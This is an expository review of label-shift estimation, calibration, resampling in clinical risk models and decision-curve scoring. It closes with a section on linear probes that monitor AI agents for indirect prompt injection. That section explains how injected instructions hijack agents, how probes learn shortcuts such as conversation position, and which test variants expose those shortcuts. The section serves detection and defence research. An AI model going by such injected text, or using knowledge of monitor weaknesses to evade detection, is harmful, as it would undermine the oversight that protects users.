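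### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM treats the model's probabilities as correct for the old population. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, give an example that shows the cost of a mistake. A classifier trained on two equally common classes is right about a share t of each class, but always gives its chosen class a probability of c. If the new base rate is π, then even with unlimited unlabelled data,

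estimated base rate − π = (c − t)(1 − 2π) / (2c − 1)

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time but assigns its predictions a probability of 0.90. If the true base rate has fallen to 10%, EM would estimate it at 20%, while the confusion-matrix method would return 10% because it uses the measured accuracy. EM's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the distance of the new base rate from 50%, so it is largest when the correction matters most.

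Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T chosen on labelled validation data. This cannot repair a bias towards one class. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to messages of which 10% are complaints, their logit is zero, and zero divided by any T is still zero. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant for each class. With two classes,

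new logit = old logit / T + b

and b = −2.2 would bring those messages to 0.10. In the two-class case this is the same as Platt scaling, a much older method.

Class bias especially harms EM because it resembles a change in the base rate. The next table, from Alexandari and colleagues, gives errors on CIFAR10 photographs after severe simulated shifts. Each value is the median squared error in the ratio of new to old class proportions, multiplied by 1,000. The experiments used 8,000 validation and 8,000 test images.

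| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix, using average probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 |

Without calibration, EM was almost nine times worse than the confusion-matrix method. Temperature scaling barely helped, but with the bias terms EM was nearly five times better. On CIFAR100, however, which has 100 classes, the regularised confusion-matrix method had lower errors than EM when the shift was mild and the samples were large. On photographs of diabetic patients' retinas, where the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with bias correction.

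Alexandari and colleagues also changed EM's starting proportions from each class's share of the labels to the model's average probabilities on validation data. Suppose the router's average complaint probability on the old messages is 0.20, although only 10% were complaints. If EM starts from 10%, its first pass on unshifted messages gives 20%, and the estimate falsely indicates a rise in complaints. Alexandari and colleagues proved that, with enough unshifted data, EM stays at its starting proportions only if those are the model's average probabilities.

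### How the two methods are related

Garg and colleagues show that both methods do the same thing with different amounts of detail. Under label shift, any summary z of a message keeps the same distribution within each class. Its distribution over all the new messages is therefore a mixture,

p_new(z) = Σ_y p_old(z|y) × p_new(y)

and the task is to find the class proportions p_new(y) that reproduce it. In the confusion-matrix method, z is the predicted class. In EM with a calibrated model, z is the full set of probabilities. The router example gave 40% both ways because its probabilities took only two values and so held no more information than the flags.

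Finer probabilities from the router would make the bank's estimate of the base rate more precise. Suppose the router marked some of its flags as certain, covering 40% of complaints and 1% of other messages, while its remaining flags covered another 40% of complaints and 9% of other messages. With 10,000 new messages and a base rate of 1%, the standard error from sampling those messages would drop from 0.44 to 0.28 percentage points. If the bank knows these rates exactly, the gain is the same as from having 2.4 times as many messages.

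In experiments on MNIST digits, CIFAR10 and artificial data, Garg and colleagues found that EM with bias-corrected calibration had the lowest error at every severity of shift. When they gave it only the coarse probabilities that a confusion matrix provides, its advantage disappeared. They concluded that EM does better because of the detail in the probabilities, not because it maximises a likelihood.

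EM's error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled messages, and the other depends on how well calibrated the model is. At a bank that receives thousands of messages an hour, the first part soon becomes negligible, but the second remains until someone improves the calibration, which usually requires labelled messages.

### Updating the proportions one message at a time

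Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method called LEIP that counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the new inputs for which the model is most confident. The share to set aside is the lowest recall of any class on validation data.
2. Count the predicted classes in this group as a first estimate of the proportions.
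3. Take the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. Correct each one's probabilities with the current estimate, add its most probable class to the count, and update the estimate.
4. Use the final estimate to correct every input once more, and count the resulting labels.

LEIP uses only the most probable class after correction, so the probabilities can be less exact than EM requires. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR10 and MNIST, with 50 random shifts at each of several severities. LEIP's mean squared error on CIFAR10 (again multiplied by 1,000) was 0.57, compared with 1.23 for EM and 1.47 for the regularised confusion-matrix method, when they used bias-corrected temperature scaling, 2,500 validation images and a moderate shift. LEIP had the lowest error in all 36 comparisons that used calibration with both scaling and class biases.

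According to the paper, LEIP consistently outperforms EM, but in its tables EM had the lower error on MNIST with plain temperature scaling, at every shift severity and validation size. On uncalibrated CIFAR10 models under severe shift, the regularised confusion-matrix method had much lower error than both. With 4,000 validation images, for example, its error was 2.60 and LEIP's was 9.41.

Zhang and colleagues did not test LEIP on text, and the classes in both of their image sets are about equally common in training. Because LEIP counts labels, a class that is rare in training could be a problem. The bank's router gives even flagged messages a complaint probability of only 0.471, so "complaint" is never the most probable class. LEIP would start with a count of zero complaints, every correction would multiply the complaint probability by zero, and the final estimate of the complaint share would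 be 0% instead of 40%. Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier, which this router is not, but detectors for rare classes are often similar to it.

Two of their other findings also concern EM. When calibration was poor, both methods had lower error if the estimated proportions were divided by the counted share of each label in the validation data instead of by the model's average probabilities. This goes against the advice of Alexandari and colleagues, and the better choice may depend on the strength of the model's class bias. They also found that using the estimates to correct predictions after severe shifts slightly raised accuracy but substantially lowered average recall across classes, because the corrected model assigned fewer inputs to rare classes.

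### Models with no training proportions

All of these methods compare the new messages with an old population with known class proportions. A bank might instead use a general-purpose model not trained on its messages. Iqbal and colleagues studied typed decision models, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each. They tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, and two open models, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. For comparison, they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller language model, on each task's training data.

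For a classifier that has no class proportions from training for the task, Iqbal and colleagues used the model's average prediction on a set of old, unlabelled messages as an implicit prior. Expectation-maximization (EM) then starts from this average, as in the version by Alexandari and colleagues.

Iqbal and colleagues used five public datasets covering requests to digital assistants (CLINC150 and HWU64), sentiment in financial news (FPB), hate speech (HateXplain) and question types (TREC-6). On the two assistant datasets, the models chose among 18 to 22 intents that always included the right one, which is easier than choosing among all of them. To simulate a shift, they drew random class proportions centred on those of the training data and resampled the test set to match.

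To measure calibration error, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by the probability of the top option and averaged the gap between stated probability and accuracy. The next table gives Jev's error before any shift and the change that EM with the implicit prior made under 50 moderate shifts, both in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classes | Jev's calibration error before shift | Change from EM under shift |
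|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 4.2 | −1.1 |
| FPB | 3 | 9.5 | −2.7 |
| HateXplain | 3 | 27.9 | −1.8 |

Only the changes on FPB and HateXplain were statistically significant after Iqbal and colleagues corrected for their 35 planned tests. On FPB, five other sets of 50 shifts gave reductions of 1.7 to 2.5 points, so the 2.7-point reduction is probably a little high. Jev's answers also vary between identical calls, which moved its calibration error by up to 1.2 points.

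Jev's calibration error before the shift was much larger than the error the shift added. On FPB, moderate shifts added an average of 0.2 points to the original 9.5, and severe shifts added 0.8. On HateXplain, severe shifts added 2.5 points. Before any shift, Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the HateXplain test examples but was right about only 67.4% of those. A bank with the same problem would have a misleading 90% confidence threshold even before an outage.

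Iqbal and colleagues found a similar result with thresholds, which they set so that each model accepted 80% of the old examples and would pass the rest to a human. On FPB, moderate shifts raised the share of errors among Jev's accepted answers from 20.5% to 20.9%, while the fine-tuned DeBERTa's share was 7.9%. Switching from Jev to DeBERTa would have made far more difference than correcting for the shift.

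These are averages over many shifts, but a bank faces only one. The worst single shift raised Jev's error rate among accepted answers by 22 points on HateXplain. The small average increases in calibration error probably also combine shifts that raised it with shifts that lowered it, which would explain how EM could remove more error on FPB than the average shift added.

### What labels add

EM without labels improves calibration much less than recalibration with labels. On HateXplain, EM alone lowered Jev's average calibration error under moderate shift from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Bias-corrected temperature scaling with 1,921 labelled development examples, followed by EM, lowered it to 7.1. For Nimble-9B on FPB, the same combination lowered the error from 27.1 to 3.5 points with 775 labelled examples. The labels came from before the shift, so the bank could use its old messages.

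Most of this gain came from repairing the original miscalibration. The recalibrated models started from a much lower error, but it still rose when the class proportions changed. On HateXplain, it rose by 1.5 to 3.1 points for the models without task training, more than it did for their uncorrected versions. Temperature scaling alone transferred poorly, and its calibration error rose more under shift than that of the raw probabilities in 31 of 35 model-dataset combinations.

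The implicit prior can be the right starting point for EM even when it is far from the true proportions. Neutral sentences make up 59.5% of FPB's development set, but Jev's average probability for them was 41.0% and Nimble-9B's was 22.7%. Under shift, EM raised Jev's calibration error from 10.7 to 17.2 points when it started from the true proportions, but lowered it to 8.9 when it started from the implicit prior. Jev tends to underrate neutral sentences, and EM treats this tendency as a shortage of neutral sentences in the new data if it starts from the true proportions. Starting from the implicit prior avoids this error because EM then adjusts only for a change in Jev's average prediction, though it does not correct the underrating.

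Another label-free correction did worse. To cancel any built-in preference for an option, it divides each option's probability by the probability the model gives that option for an empty or meaningless text. On FPB, it raised Jev's calibration error under shift from 10.7 to 47.2 points.

Rescaling also can't help when a model gives the correct option a probability of zero, because the probability stays zero under any new base rate. Jev, which returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, gave the correct option a zero on between 0.4% and 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

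### When the messages themselves change

Iqbal and colleagues changed only the class frequencies, which they acknowledge is the best case for prior correction. A real outage would also change what people write. Customers who used to complain about fees would complain that they can't log in, and the router may not classify these messages as complaints.

Suppose the router's recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while its false-positive rate stays at 0.10. With 40% complaints, it flags 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 26% of messages. The bank still assumes a recall of 0.80, so it estimates a base rate of (0.26 − 0.10)/0.70, or 23%. EM gives the same estimate. The corrected probability that an unflagged message is a complaint is then 6%, but 27% of unflagged messages are complaints. Using the true base rate of 40% would raise the corrected probability only to 13%, because the likelihood ratio is also based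 on the old recall.

If customers with ordinary questions also mention the outage, raising the false-positive rate to 0.25, the flag rate becomes 35% and the estimated base rate 36%. This estimate is close to the true 40% only because two errors offset each other. The bank could avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of the new messages. A sample of 200 would measure a 40% base rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, however the messages are worded, but at a 1% base rate it would contain only about two complaints.

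The largest test of changes in both class proportions and the inputs within each class is *RLSbench* by Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), who call this combination relaxed label shift. They combined 14 datasets of images, tables and text into 560 pairs of training and deployment data. The text came from CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the comments are grouped by the demographic group they concern. Within each pair, the inputs of a class changed in some natural way, such as coming from a new hospital or region or being drawn in a new style. They then also changed the class proportions in the deployment data, from not at all to severely.

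Researchers trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 methods of domain adaptation, which use unlabelled deployment data to adjust a model. When the class proportions stayed the same, popular methods often beat a model trained only on the original data. As the proportions moved further apart, this advantage shrank, and under severe shifts many methods did worse than no adaptation. One common approach makes the training and deployment embeddings look alike. If 10% of the old messages and 40% of the new ones are complaints, matching the two sets overall requires placing some complaints among the other messages.

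Garg, Erickson and colleagues found prior correction useful as part of a larger procedure. In each round of training, they balanced the classes in the training data and, using the model's predicted labels, in the deployment data. After training, they applied prior correction by estimating the new class proportions and reweighting the model's outputs to match. The procedure often raised the accuracy of existing methods by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts, and made a difference of less than half a point when the proportions had not changed.

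Prior correction can still help after a moderate change within the classes, but the estimated proportions are no longer guaranteed to be right. The gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the final reweighting contributed. A rise in accuracy can also hide the loss of recall on rare classes that Zhang and colleagues saw.

An outage may produce messages that fit none of the router's topics. Iqbal and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a simple classifier chose which group of options each model would see. The classifier left out the right option for 6.2% of CLINC150 requests and 7.0% of HWU64 requests. On these requests, the typed decision models and their underlying general language models had an average confidence of 70% to 84%, compared with 42% to 51% for the fine-tuned DeBERTa. Changing the class proportions cannot correct these answers, and a 90% confidence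 threshold for human review would miss some of them.

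## Clinical models moved between populations with different disease rates

The base rate of a disease can change when a model moves to another clinic, even if neither clinic's patients have changed. Family doctors refer the patients who seem most likely to be ill, so a disease is usually more common in a specialist hospital than in general care.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. Of these tumours, 20% were malignant. The rate might be 2% in a general clinic, because it also sees women whose cysts don't need surgery.

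Suppose a model trained on the surgical patients gives one woman a 40% probability of cancer. Her odds are 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the average surgical patient, so her likelihood ratio is 2.7. In the general clinic, the average odds are 0.020. Multiplying these by 2.7 gives her odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.2%. If the clinic refers women to a surgeon when their risk is at least 10%, it would refer her only if it used the uncorrected score.

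### Medical images at new disease rates

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of changes in prevalence on 30 public image classification tasks. The data included X-rays, MRI scans, retinal photographs and endoscopy images. Each task had two to eight classes and 1,200 to 121,583 images.

They trained a network for each task and tested it on a balanced set. They then sampled deployment sets in which the most common class was 1 to 10 times as frequent as the rarest. At a ratio of 10, the rarer class in a two-class task makes up 9% of the images. Only the class proportions changed, so this is label shift by design.

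Calibration error generally grew with the ratio. Temperature scaling alone did not fix it, so Godau and colleagues used the bias-corrected version, which adds a constant for each class. When fitting these constants, they weighted each calibration image by its class's share in deployment divided by its share in the calibration data. If half of the calibration images but only 9% of deployment images show disease, each diseased image counts 0.18 times and each healthy one 1.82 times. This kept calibration error close to zero at every ratio they tried.

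Choosing the most probable class after this recalibration also gave the best possible accuracy at every ratio and reduced errors by an average of 25% compared with the unadjusted networks. Thresholds that Godau and colleagues had tuned on the balanced test set were no longer the best after the shift.

The balanced test also predicted deployment performance poorly. For unadjusted networks, F1 differed between the balanced test and deployment by up to 0.46, and accuracy by up to 0.18. For recalibrated networks, accuracy differed by up to 0.41, but this probably doesn't mean that recalibration did harm, because a network adjusted for a rare disease labels more images as healthy, which lowers its accuracy on balanced data and raises it in deployment.

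Godau and colleagues recommend reporting expected cost instead, which weights each class's error rate by the cost of the error and the class's expected share in deployment. With a recall of 0.80, a false-positive rate of 0.10 and equal costs, expected cost is 0.15 on balanced data and 0.109 when 9% of patients are ill. Calculating the second figure requires an estimate of the disease rate but no new images. The estimate can be rough, since the results held when they added random errors to it. They also found 53 recent papers that used the same datasets, only one of which explicitly mentioned recalibration.

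When a model moves to a new population, the scanner often changes too. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs much as a change in disease rate does. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike help with changes in image characteristics but fail when the disease rate has changed, so a hospital needs to know which kind of change it has. The paper's method distinguished the two, and recognised mixtures of them, on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

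### Resampling in risk models

Developers of clinical risk models often balance the classes before training. Random undersampling deletes records of healthy patients, and random oversampling duplicates records of ill ones. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates an artificial ill patient by selecting a real one and one of that patient's nearest neighbours among the other ill patients, then choosing a random point on the line between them. From a woman of 40 with a 60 mm tumour and a woman of 50 with an 80 mm tumour, it might create a woman of 45 with a 70 mm tumour.

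Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested all three methods on the ovarian data. Their logistic regressions used the patient's age, the diameter of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it. They trained the models on data from 2,695 women, of whom 518 had cancer, and tested them on data from 674, of whom 140 had cancer.

Resampling did not improve the ranking of patients (AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout), and it made the predicted risks much too high. Correcting the average risk would require lowering the resampled models' logits by 1.32 to 1.50, while the other models' logits needed almost no change. This is consistent with prior correction, in which raising the share of cancer cases from 19.2% to 50% adds 1.44 to every logit. With that shift, a woman with a 10% risk would receive a predicted risk of 32%.

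At the standard threshold of 0.5, the models trained without resampling found only about 30% of the cancers, with a false-positive rate of 4%. Resampling, the usual fix, raised recall, but so did lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data. With either method, recall was 69% to 75% and the false-positive rate was 22% to 26%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors and disease rates of 1%, 10% or 30%. Resampling never raised the median AUROC in the scenarios with a 1% disease rate. Undersampling often lowered AUROC, which is unsurprising because at a 1% disease rate it reduces 2,500 patients to about 50.

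Adjusting the model's intercept using the original training data corrected the average predicted risk in nearly every scenario. But SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the predicted risks too extreme, which adjusting the intercept can't correct.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Overestimated risks matter because doctors use them to decide whom to treat. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the consequences with net benefit. If a doctor treats patients whose predicted risk is at least t, then among N patients

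net benefit = (true positives)/N − [t/(1 − t)] × (false positives)/N

The threshold t reflects how many unnecessary treatments the doctor would accept for each necessary one, such as nine at t = 0.1. A decision curve plots net benefit against t and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and Elkin introduced this method, decision-curve analysis, in 2006.

The ovarian results show why the stated risk has to be accurate. A recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 24%, both near the middle of the ranges above, would give 101 true positives and 128 false positives among the 674 women. For a doctor who chose a threshold of 0.192, the net benefit is (101 − 0.24 × 128)/674, or 0.10.

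A resampled model makes about the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5. But a doctor who chooses 0.5 will accept at most one unnecessary referral for each necessary one, so the net benefit is (101 − 128)/674, or −0.04, which is worse than referring nobody. In the published decision curves, the resampled models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above.

### The case for resampling

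Logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the data, which rewards accurate probabilities. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* wrongly says that it minimises overall classification error and therefore favours the majority class, which is the usual argument for balancing the classes. On the ovarian data, the models trained without resampling gave risks that were right on average, but they missed most of the cancers because 0.5 was a poor threshold.

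A better argument for resampling is that it might improve the ranking in more flexible models, which van den Goorbergh and colleagues did not test. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues tested this in *Tipping the Balance* (2026), using ten clinical datasets with over 600,000 patients and disease rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. Their eight types of model included boosted trees and neural networks. None of the three resampling methods systematically improved AUROC, and SMOTE lowered it by a median of 0.01.

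The one exception was a random forest that predicted low blood glucose in intensive care, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking probably got worse among the patients with the highest scores.

Resampling also made the probabilities less accurate. Andersen and colleagues found that the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080. In some models, resampling did more than shift the logits by a constant. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, oversampling should shift the logits by 3.2. One set of boosted trees needed a correction of 3.27. Models built with AutoGluon, an automated tool, needed only 1.36, but their predicted risks had also become too extreme. Flexible models can memorise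 repeated patients, which may explain the difference.

One of the ten comparisons, for cardiovascular death, looks unreliable. The model without resampling had a Brier score of 0.201, much worse than the 0.026 it would have scored by giving every patient a risk of 2.7%, the actual rate. It may already have included some form of class weighting.

Other recent work agrees with the main result. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarizes two such studies. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), machine-learning models trained without resampling always had calibration equal to or better than that of models trained with it, and recalibration could not always fix the resampled models. In a 2024 study of 1,566 models on four health databases, random resampling generally did not raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks.

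Andersen and colleagues tested only resampling that made the classes equal in size, so milder resampling might do less harm. Undersampling could save computing time on a very large dataset, as long as developers correct the probabilities afterwards.

### The spectrum effect

All the corrections so far assume that ill patients are similar from place to place, and that healthy patients are too. Doctors have known since the 1970s that this is often false. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how a test's recall and false-positive rate can change with the population.

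Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood glucose for diabetes. A test with measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. Where the disease is rare, a larger share of those who have it are mild cases just above the cut-off, so recall falls. A larger share of healthy people are far below it, so the false-positive rate falls as well.

A different mix of benign cases could reverse the decision about the woman in the general clinic. Her corrected risk of 5.2% rests on the assumption that tumours like hers make up the same share of benign cases in the clinic as in the hospital. But the clinic also sees many simple cysts that never reach a surgeon. If tumours like hers are only a third as common among the clinic's benign cases, and equally common among cancers in both places, her likelihood ratio triples to 8. Her risk is then 14%, above the 10%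 threshold for referral, but no one could tell this from the clinic's disease rate alone, even if they knew it exactly.

The false-positive rate can also move in the opposite direction, depending on how researchers choose the healthy group. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. In the first study, which compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, the test has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. In the second, which uses the general population, the rates are 72% and 8%. The orthopaedic patients were easy negatives because most had no respiratory symptoms that could cause a false positive. If 10% of a family doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study's rates and 50% based on the second's.

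A positive test result can be much stronger evidence of disease in one group of patients than in another. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 1997 study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. A positive result would raise a pre-test risk of 10% to 65% in the first group and 30% in the second.

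Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smears from 1,781 women. The rates varied with age, human papillomavirus status and study setting. Only some of these factors also changed the likelihood ratios, which makes prior correction wrong.

*Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* tests two pairs of cut-offs for somatic symptom disorder, a condition of severe distress about physical symptoms, on unselected primary-care patients. The cut-offs came from studies of specialist-care groups in which the disorder was common. One pair flagged 9% of the primary-care patients and the other flagged 23%.

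The 9% was incompatible with the recall and false-positive rate that the original study had reported for that pair. It also puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If 5% of the patients had the disorder, that rate could not exceed 9.5%, even if the questionnaires missed every case. The study could not measure recall directly because the patients had no reference diagnosis.

The spectrum effect does not always appear. In a review of 23 meta-analyses cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, recall or the false-positive rate varied significantly with the disease rate in about one in three. In the pooled results, the false-positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point of disease rate, so it would fall by 2 to 9 points if the disease rate fell from 20% to 2%. A clinic can check for the effect by measuring recall and the false-positive rate on a labelled sample of its own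 patients, but at a 2% disease rate it would need thousands of patients to measure recall well.

### Scoring a model over a range of base rates

A developer whose model will go to many clinics may not know any single disease rate. In 2025, Flores and colleagues proposed averaging a model's net benefit over a range of rates. The user chooses the lowest and highest plausible disease rates, a and b, and a threshold t, which sets the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. At each rate between a and b, the method applies prior correction to the model's probabilities, flags every patient whose corrected probability is at least t, and calculates net benefit.

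The average weights disease rates uniformly on the logit scale because they can differ by orders of magnitude. If the rates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, about half the weight falls on rates below 1 in 1,000.

Flores and colleagues use a version of net benefit that adds t/(1 − t) for each healthy patient the model clears, instead of subtracting t/(1 − t) for each healthy patient it flags. At a given base rate, this raises every model's net benefit by the same amount.

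Nobody has to calculate net benefit at hundreds of base rates, because each patient has a single base rate π* at which the decision about them changes. If s is the patient's probability after correction to a balanced population,

logit(π*) = logit(t) − logit(s)

For the woman with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and t = 0.1, π* is 4%. The model would refer her in any clinic with a higher rate than that. Values of π* below a count as a, and values above b count as b. Integrating over the range then gives

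score = [A + t/(1 − t) × B] / [logit(b) − logit(a)]

where A is the average of ln[(1 − π*)/(1 − b)] over ill patients and B is the average of ln(π*/a) over healthy ones. The published formula has an extra factor of two, which does not change the order of the models.

For example, a model might give a high score to 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a low score to everyone else. Its probabilities are correct for the hospital where it was trained, which has a 20% disease rate. A second model ranks patients identically, but its developers balanced the classes by resampling and did not correct the probabilities, so its predicted odds are four times too high. The range is 2% to 20% and t is 0.1.

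| Rule | Net benefit at 2% | Net benefit at 20% | Score over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.114 | 0.240 | 0.157 |
| Resampled model | 0.114 | 0.200 | 0.142 |
| Treat no one | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Treat everyone | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.081 |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.85. The resampled model performs as well as the other in clinics with low disease rates, but in clinics where more than 11% of patients are ill, it recommends treating everyone. The difference of 0.015 between the scores is equivalent to 1.5 correctly treated patients per 100.

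Decision-curve analysis varies the threshold and normally holds the base rate at that of the test data. It suits a hospital that knows its disease rate but whose doctors disagree about how bad a missed case is. If two curves cross, neither model is better at every threshold, and users of the method have generally avoided averaging across thresholds.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows how to take such an average over a limited range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, at a fixed base rate. Limiting the range answers critics of the Brier score, which averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1, including many that they said no clinician would consider. Averaging over base rates and costs together is also possible, but the formulas become much harder to interpret, so each proposal keeps one of the two fixed.

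Flores and colleagues evaluated predictions of death in intensive care by averaging over base rates. The predictions had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients. But at equal base rates, they were less accurate for African American patients because they were badly calibrated for that group. The public sample was too small to show that this holds in the full data.

The score also assumes label shift. It reweights one set of test patients to imitate clinics with other disease rates, so a score calculated only on women who had surgery contains no information about the simple cysts seen in a general clinic.

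## Prompt-injection probes trained with different kinds of harmless text

The hypothetical infection test in the last section looked accurate because its healthy group had no coughs or colds. Easy negatives are also a problem in training data, because a classifier learns whatever separates them from the positives. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) measured this effect for indirect prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack AI agents. They kept the agents' embeddings fixed and changed the harmless text used to train the probes.

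Their detectors were probes, small classifiers trained on the embeddings of a larger model. Researchers first used probes to study what information a network's activations contain, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their more recent use as safety monitors. A probe adds little computation because the larger model computes the embeddings anyway. It can screen everything an agent reads and send only the suspicious items to a slower second check, such as another language model.

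### How a probe gets its direction

A linear probe multiplies each number in an embedding h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The weights w define a direction, and an embedding scores higher the further it lies along that direction. The simplest way to choose w is to subtract the average embedding of the negatives from the average embedding of the positives:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis also multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. In both methods, and in logistic regression, w depends on which negatives the developers chose.

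Suppose an embedding has only three numbers. The first is 1 if the text contains a request that goes against the user's wishes. The second is 2 at the point in a conversation where attacks usually arrive and 0 elsewhere. The third is 1 if the text has the formatting that attackers use. Every attack in training is then (1, 2, 1). If all the negatives come from other points in the conversation, their average is (0, 0, 0) and w is (1, 2, 1).

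Now suppose half of the negatives come from the same point in the conversation but without the attack, and the other half are harmless notices in the attackers' formatting. The negatives then average (0, 2, 0.5), so w is (1, 0, 0.5). Position no longer affects the score because it is the same in both classes. Each threshold in the table is halfway between the average scores of the two classes.

| Input | Embedding | Score with the first negatives | Score with the second negatives |
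|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with formatting | (1, 2, 1) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Attack without formatting | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless notice with formatting | (0, 2, 1) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Same point, no attack | (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Another point, no attack | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold | | 3 | 0.875 |

The first probe flags everything that occurs at the usual point of attack. The second flags only the two attacks.

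Adding more negatives of the same kind can only reduce sampling error, because it doesn't change their expected average. With k positives and n negatives, the variance of each weight is roughly proportional to 1/k + 1/n. With 5 positives, going from 5 negatives to 1,750 halves the sum from 0.40 to about 0.20. With 100 positives, going from 100 negatives to a very large number also halves it, but only from 0.02 to about 0.01.

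Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found the same pattern with other kinds of probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. On spam emails, training with 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 when there were 1 to 10 positives, and made no difference with 50 to 150. The extra emails hardly helped the probes recognise spam in text messages, where the corresponding average changes were +0.012 and −0.011.

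### High scores without reading the text

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models, using AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They took the embedding just before each of the agent's replies and labelled it positive if the latest tool output contained injected text. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on tests where the application, the style of attack and the agent's instructions were all new.

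The negatives in this kind of test are other moments in attacked conversations, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. Kale and Vishwanath ran this test on a classifier with no access to the model or the text. Its only inputs were four numbers about the position in the conversation and three about the length of the prompt and tool outputs. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the negatives came from the same moment as the attack.

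Dong and colleagues considered the risk of such shortcuts. As they enlarged the training set, the gap between training and held-out AUROC narrowed, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on peculiarities of the training data. But this comparison can only reveal shortcuts that fail on the held-out data. If attacks appear at predictable points in every application, a probe that relies on position will do well on both the training and held-out data.

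*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gave an earlier warning, based on a single web agent. For injections in text, a classifier using four numbers had an AUROC of 1.000, while probes on the embeddings reached only 0.705 and 0.771. However, one of the four numbers was the difference in prompt length from a clean copy of the same step. It was zero for every negative and above zero for every positive, which guaranteed a perfect score. The seven numbers are stronger evidence because an operator could calculate them from ordinary logs.

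### Clean twins, look-alikes and harmless instructions

Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They built their test cases from attacks that put the attacker's request in a formatted block presented as a message from the user. For each attack, they made four variants at the same point in the same task.

| Test case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
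|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The attacker's request in the formatted block | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the block | Yes |
| Clean twin | The tool output from a run of the same task with no injection | No |
| Look-alike | The same block with a harmless notice, such as a new meeting time | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop | No |

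They tested each probe in two settings. For seen applications, they trained on some tasks from all four AgentDojo applications and tested on other tasks from the same four. For new applications, they trained on two applications and tested on the other two.

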